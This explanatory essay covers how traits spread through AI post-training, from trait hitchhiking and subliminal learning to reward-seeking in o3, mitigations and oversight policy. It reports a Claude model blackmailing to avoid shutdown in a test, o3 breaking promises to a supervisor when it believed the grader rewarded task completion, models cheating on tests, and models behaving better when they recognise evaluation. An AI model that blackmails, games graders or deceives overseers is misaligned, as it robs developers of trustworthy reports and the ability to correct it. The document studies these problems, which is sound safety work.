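Training on correct answers can make a trait more common even if nobody rewards it. Suppose that in 20% of its attempts, a model accepts a user's hint without checking it. Those attempts are right 60% of the time and the others 40%. The model accepted the hint in about 27% of the correct attempts, so a model trained on them will do so about 27% of the time. If the success rates stay the same on each round's new problems, the share reaches 65% after five rounds. A trait that starts at 20% and is equally common in right and wrong attempts stays at 20%.

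Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a general rule. Let z measure how strongly an output shows a trait, and let w be the factor by which a training step changes that output's probability. Then

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z).

The covariance is positive whenever training favours outputs that show the trait, for whatever reason. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a trait's average.

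To test the rule, they trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint that was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. After 100 updates, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely predicted the change. But following hints was a real shortcut to reward for these models, so the experiment provides less evidence about traits that merely accompany success.

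In a 2025 test with an invented company, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of the relevant scenarios when it faced being shut down. Palat reports in *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude’s blackmail behaviour?* that Anthropic traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. The company believes its post-training at the time made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

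### Subliminal learning

In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model could pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with small open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

1. A "teacher" model gets an instruction to love a particular animal, such as wolves.
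2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A "student" model trains on the remaining numbers without seeing the teacher's instruction.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

In one setting, a student model based on Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. The numbers in its training data mean nothing to a human reader, so a filter that looks for mentions of wolves would find nothing to remove.

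Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same base model or closely matched ones. A short calculation shows why this might matter. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the student with its weights changed by a small amount d. For any set of inputs, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the outputs. The two models' outputs then differ by about Jd. Training the student to reduce the squared difference moves its weights in the direction JᵀJd, and

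d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

So the first small step can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs are about. If the two models start from different weights, d is no longer small and the argument fails. Even if they start from the same weights, the argument doesn't guarantee that the student picks up any particular trait. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher whose weights are unchanged and whose behaviour comes from an instruction, as in Nief's version.

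The effect was fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Transfer was strongest when that set was neither very small nor very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the surrounding text. For the student that mentioned wolves half the time, both the training and test prompts included the standard Qwen instruction, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud". When the instruction was left out of the test, the rate fell to 12.9%. Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect.

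Still, Nief and colleagues can't explain the original results with OpenAI's models, which were more reliable, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

When a company trains a successor on its own model's output, the two often share a base model. R1 started from the same base model as R1-Zero, whose solutions it learned from, and methods such as STaR return to the original model every round. A successor with a new base model should be much less exposed to hidden transfer. OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-5 shares a base with o3. On this evidence, hidden transfer is probably a smaller danger than ordinary imitation, because a student trained on programs that cheat on their tests and pass the filter learns to cheat whatever its base model.

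### Learning to seek reward

A trait that helps a model score well in almost any kind of training is more concerning than a preference for wolves. Reward-seeking may be such a trait. A reward-seeking model works out what the grader will reward and does that, even when users or developers want something else. This is hard to detect because the model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

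Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. If G is the grader, D the other authority and f a style, the measure is

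gap = R(G wants f, D wants the opposite) − R(G wants the opposite, D wants f),

where R is how often the model writes in style f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The documents had to describe both parties, because a model that learned only the grader's taste might assume that everyone shared it.

The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please a known authority, and it mostly identified the right authority. They then applied it to four versions saved during a reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The gaps between those three changed much less. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

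The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

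The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. So the documents mainly made it honest when it believed honesty would score well. This is a serious problem for safety testing, because a model like this might behave well in every test it expects someone to grade, and developers who penalise its bad behaviour might only teach it more about what they grade.

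Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. In the same comparison for Kimi K2.5, the gaps were 15 and 2 points, so the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. One failure on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. The amount and type of training may matter.

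*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to explain which traits spread. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. The forum post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model.

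Suppose, for example, that a habit suited to one environment is at first 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking, and that each round of practice doubles the odds of any strategy it rewards. After 20 rounds in a single environment, both strategies have gained equally and the habit keeps its lead. With four environments and five rounds in each, the odds of each specialised habit double five times, while the odds of reward-seeking double 20 times because it works in all four. Reward-seeking therefore gains a factor of 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, on each habit and ends up about 33 times as likely. The example assumes that practice at reward-seeking carries over perfectly between environments, which won't happen in real training.

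### Limiting what passes on

Developers can filter training data, vary it, and test each model before it trains the next. But filtering removes only the flaws that the filter can detect, and if the prediction about varied training is right, adding more kinds of scored tasks could make reward-seeking worse. The remedies with the best evidence so far change what the training teaches.

OpenAI researchers supplemented the usual reinforcement learning with a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 tests of deception, reward hacking and related problems. Training on health conversations alone also reduced reward hacking, so good behaviour can spread between subjects. The model was also harder to corrupt with hostile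 prompts or harmful further training, which is encouraging for self-improvement over many rounds.

Explaining the reasons for good behaviour may also help. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a method by Chloe Li and colleagues, in which a model reads documents about its intended values before it sees examples of the right behaviour. In tests where an agent learned it was about to be shut down, the method cut one 32-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful actions from 54% to 7%. Nobody has tested whether the improvement survives reinforcement learning, the stage that matters most here. Anthropic similarly reports that in the blackmail case, examples of good behaviour weren't enough, and teaching Claude why blackmail was wrong worked better. The company says newer models no longer resort to blackmail.

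The company Goodfire tried rewarding models for how they reach an answer. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* reports that the company gave small models mathematics puzzles and a file of answers they were not supposed to open. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time. Goodfire then penalised cheating using a probe, a tiny model that detects signs of it in another model's internal activity, and says the cheating fell sharply. The models were about 1/300 the size of leading ones, and a larger model might learn to cheat in ways the probe misses.

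An Anthropic experiment suggests that the damage from bad training may not spread to a model's other behavior. In August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues trained a Claude model on the worst environments they could find, including ones that rewarded cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that this "Hacker Opus" cheated inventively on benchmarks but behaved no worse than the normal model elsewhere. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it complied with such requests when the prompt stated that it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible.

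That is more reassuring for someone chatting with Claude than for someone using it to build the next Claude. The learned cheating appeared on scored tasks, and automated AI research consists largely of such tasks, such as raising a benchmark result or making a program faster.

Testing each generation could catch some problems before they spread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes measuring, before reinforcement learning begins, how common a behaviour is and how much better it scores than the alternatives. These measurements made it possible to predict whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards. A developer could use these predictions to change the rewards before an expensive run, but only for behaviours that someone thinks to measure.

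The newest models seem to cheat less. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, reported in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. Several other companies' models had rates above 10%. So flaws don't inevitably accumulate from one generation to the next. However, a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and the o3 results show why such a model could score well without having better aims.

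### Models that outsiders don't see

Outsiders can test only the models they have access to. If a company keeps its strongest models for producing training data, as Branwen suggested, and sells only smaller models that learned from them, customers might never see the intermediate generations, just as Go players never saw most of the versions that led to the final AlphaGo Zero. Outside researchers could then study a trait that arose several generations back only in the later models that inherited it.

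The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In the essay that Forethought published, Ord interpreted it as requiring oversight only once a company deploys the model. A company could therefore make its internal models much more capable without anyone outside knowing. Policymakers and the public couldn't try those models, so support for regulation would develop more slowly and the eventual release would be more of a shock. Ord concluded that rules requiring companies to disclose their current capabilities and immediate plans would be very valuable.

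Epoch AI's 2025 essay argued that companies would not turn inward in this way. They can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to use, or save on training and let it think longer. In the past, the best policy has been to spend roughly equal amounts on the two, and the essay's author expected reasoning models to be no different. A calculation with Ord's own rule of thumb supports this. He estimates that multiplying thinking time by ten is worth about as much as multiplying training by 10^0.7. If T is the cost of training and I the cost of use, a company that wants a given capability as cheaply as possible has to minimise

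T + I, with T × I^0.7 held constant.

The solution is I = 0.7T, so about 41% of the computing power goes to running models. The calculation leaves out the value of training data for later models, which might change this split. The essay's author also called the forecast speculative.

Even if the forecast is right, it only partly answers Ord. A company could divide its computing power equally and still serve customers with one model while a stronger, unreleased one helps build the next. METR's assessment of Anthropic included several such unreleased models. Competition gives companies a reason to release models quickly, but it doesn't make them release every generation.

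Rules based on the inputs to training can also miss progress. Pachocki has proposed that AI companies limit their speed by agreeing on a bound for pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In a reply for Anthropic, summarised in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Jared Kaplan points out that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing this loss, and his figures for OpenAI's models show this.

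| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Limits on training compute have a similar weakness. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American executive order that Ord discussed. He would prefer a combination of measures, including tests of finished models, independent auditors inside companies, and a delay before a company uses a new frontier model to develop its successor.

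### Company thresholds and outside evaluators

Companies' own safety policies can take effect before a release, and some contain thresholds for AI that does AI research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two such thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth as long as in 2024 and this pace lasts several months.

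Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. A comparable threshold in its 2025 policy was two years of progress in one year, measured against the average rate from 2018 to 2024. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its current threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

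A threshold that counts expected progress avoids the delay that worried Ord, because it can be crossed before a model is released or even finished. But it relies heavily on the judgement of Anthropic, which wrote the threshold, holds most of the evidence and decided that the threshold had been crossed. The announcement is good evidence of what the company expects, but it doesn't show that current models can drive the research themselves.

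Outside evaluators could check such judgements if they had enough access. Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get access similar to an employee's. In November OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo planned to send six people for four months to examine, among other things, whether training had encouraged models to work secretly against their developers.

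By early December, OpenAI and Apollo Research were arguing in public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Alexander Meinke of Apollo, who also worked on the o3 study, complained that OpenAI had limited the evaluation to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the offer, and that the evaluators had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitoring tools and staff, and could ask for more. Neither side has identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so it is hard to tell how restrictive the limits are.

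Examining a single reinforcement learning run, however large, would show the evaluators only part of what a model inherited. They could look for signs that the run had strengthened reward-seeking, as reinforcement learning did in o3. To find out whether a trait came from an earlier model, they would also need access to that model, the data it generated and the filters used to select that data.
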